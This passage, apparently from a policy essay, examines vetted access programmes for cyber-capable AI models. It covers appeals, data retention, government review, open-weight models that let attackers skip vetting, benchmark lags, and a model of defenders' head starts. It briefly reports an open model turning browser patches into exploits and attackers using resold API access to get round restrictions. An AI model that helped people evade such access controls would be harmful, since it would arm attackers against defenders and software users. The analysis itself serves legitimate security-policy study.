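| 10% | 1 in 8,000 | No |

Almost 50,000 additional honest people get access with the stricter reviewers, and the group remains safe enough to help, but with the laxer reviewers the developer would have been better off without appeals. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a second review should look for new evidence rather than repeat the same check.

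Anthropic suggests that rejected applicants reapply when they have stronger evidence. Someone who applies for Red Team Access but qualifies only for Defense Access can use the lower tier in the meantime. Losing access may be worse than never getting it, because a testing firm may have promised work that depends on the model. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies, and its programme rules describe no way to appeal.

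An attack that a client has authorized can look just like an unauthorized one, so false alarms are inevitable. Anthropic may need to suspend an account immediately if someone seems to be using it to attack a power station. It could still promise that a person would review the case within a few days and explain the decision.

European data protection law gives people some right to human review when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. That right might cover a freelancer who loses work after an automated rejection, although no court seems to have ruled on whether it applies to these programmes.

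### What members give up in privacy

The data retention that Anthropic normally requires is a particular worry for penetration testers, whose conversations may describe unfixed holes in a client's network. Anyone who stole the records could learn how to break in. But without stored records, a developer would find it much harder to catch an attacker who spreads a job over many innocent-looking requests, or to work out afterwards what happened.

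Organizations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos models can use the programme for internal work with zero data retention. The exemption doesn't cover security products they build for customers. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, only organizations with an exemption can join for now, because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of activity that Anthropic's systems flag. On one of Google's cloud platforms, members must turn on data sharing with Anthropic.

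Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards will leave the data in the customer's own cloud systems, which should protect clients' secrets better than keeping a copy at Anthropic. How much it helps an investigation will depend on whether a malicious customer can delete or alter the evidence, and on how quickly Anthropic can see it.

Approval for Daybreak doesn't grant zero data retention or end an existing retention arrangement. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit the use of its permissive models where it can't see how they are being used. A project with zero retention now needs a feature called Private Safety Processing to use GPT-6 Cyber. The name suggests that the feature runs safety checks without ordinary storage.

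All of these alternatives are for organizations. An independent researcher in Anthropic's lowest tier has no obvious way to get an exemption from data retention. Shevlane listed users' privacy as an open problem in 2022, and it remains unsolved for individuals.

### The government's part

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. The company doesn't name the agency, publish the criteria or say whether officials can veto an applicant.

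Officials can contribute secret intelligence. They may know, for instance, that a respectable-looking firm works for a foreign spy agency, which Anthropic couldn't learn from a business register. IAPS makes the more general point that AI companies design access programmes without a full view of the threats.

The arrangement is more awkward for other countries, because a European team that wants to test its own power grid at this level needs a review in which a foreign government takes part. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that foreign users can lose it. The export controls on Fable 5 had already shown that risk in June.

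Governments have otherwise written little about how developers should check their customers. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, mentions limiting access to vetted users as one possible safeguard. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but it doesn't cover whom they should admit. No US or EU law from 2025 or 2026 seems to specify what evidence an applicant must show or what reasons a company must give.

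The US government has taken steps to protect its own access, but a private testing firm has no such protection. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes a June 2026 national security memorandum that requires agencies to prevent vendors from disabling or substantially changing important systems on their own.

An article in War on the Rocks calls on the US administration to decide who gets full-strength cyber tools. It proposes verified and logged access for federal agencies, critical infrastructure operators and cleared contractors, with emergency onboarding after a major incident. Emergency onboarding deserves wider use, because even Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is slow for a company under attack, as Hugging Face was in July.

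Shevlane expected people to object that structured access gives AI companies too much power. He replied, in part, that publishing a model doesn't make decisions about it democratic, because it only lets each person use the model as they like. For the public to have a say, a government or an independent body would have to set the rules. He suggested a central organization that could host many developers' models and decide who may use each one. His answer is good in theory, but nobody has built such a body for the cyber programmes.

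He also doubted that open release would help the weak. He compared it to making handcuffs widely available, which mainly helps the police because only they may arrest people. The comparison fits workplace surveillance better than security research, where one freelancer with a strong enough model can find a serious flaw in a giant company's product.

Commercial interests also complicate the decision. Commey points out that restricting a model can protect a company's subscription income and keep customers dependent on the company, whether or not it makes anyone safer. Publishing a model can also be selfish, if the developer gains customers while other people are harmed by misuse.

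### Can attackers simply download a model?

Attackers can get around vetting, just as they can get around refusals, by using an open-weight model. If that model is good enough, vetting delays only honest people.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre provided some support for this objection in November 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using agent software, much of it designed for penetration testers, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

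But the NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses these attackers used were new, that the tools gave them no abilities beyond a typical attacker's, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks. The agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people. Higher tiers are meant to guard rarer skills, such as finding unknown flaws and turning them into exploits, so a rise in ordinary attacks doesn't show that the tiers have failed. The trade in resold access suggests that some attackers still want something from closed models, though it may only be convenience. Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from China, is free to download, but its developer recommends at least 64 specialized chips to run it.

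Several groups have measured how far open models trail closed ones in cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models by release date, using short tasks and simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One network has about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to attack. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI.

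| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed, but it can still be wide on particular skills. The British and American AI institutes tested Kimi K3 in July for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and the tests included a benchmark for writing exploits. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

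Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, one would match it between August and November. AISI warns against predicting this because Mythos Preview was one of the largest jumps it had seen, and open models may take longer to repeat it.

### What a delay of some months is worth

According to Commey, early access to a model is useful only if the chosen defenders have protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone.

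Suppose that the developer never releases the model without safeguards. Let A be the average time attackers take to get an equivalent model, and D the average time a defender takes to find a flaw, fix it and install the fix. If each side is equally likely to finish in any given month, however long it has already been trying, the chance that the defender finishes first is

A / (A + D)

With attackers taking six months on average, this gives:

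| Defender's average time | Chance of finishing first |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 86% |
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 50% |
| 12 months | 33% |

A six-month lead is very useful to a software company that can patch its own product in a month, but much less useful to a hospital that takes a year, even if the hospital's software suppliers were in the first group. Attackers also get access at different times. A spy agency may steal a model or buy access through a middleman long before the average criminal has one, while a bored teenager may have to wait until one is free to download.

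For this reason Commey asks whom a restriction delays. A restriction gives the best-equipped attackers an advantage if they find substitutes faster than excluded defenders do, but it may still be worthwhile because it holds back many less skilled attackers. In Commey's model, each of four policies, from tight control to open release with few restrictions, is best under some assumptions. The assumptions are illustrative, and nobody has measured several of the important quantities. These include how often safeguards block honest defenders and how long those defenders wait for the block to be lifted, both of which AI companies could find out from their own records.

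Fixing flaws can also help attackers for a while, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A defender who uses a restricted model to find a hundred flaws therefore also needs to deliver the fixes quickly.

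Ee and Kraprayoon compare restricted access to a pandemic lockdown, which saves lives only if people use the time to make and distribute vaccines. The delay helps most when the companies with early access use it to fix software that everyone uses, and when someone helps slower organizations install the fixes.

The case for head starts is weaker in biology. AISI's estimates cover only cybersecurity, and scientists can't prepare a vaccine against a pathogen that nobody has designed yet. They could use the time for general defences, such as better disease surveillance, but the main reason to restrict a biology model is to withhold dangerous knowledge for as long as possible from people who would misuse it.
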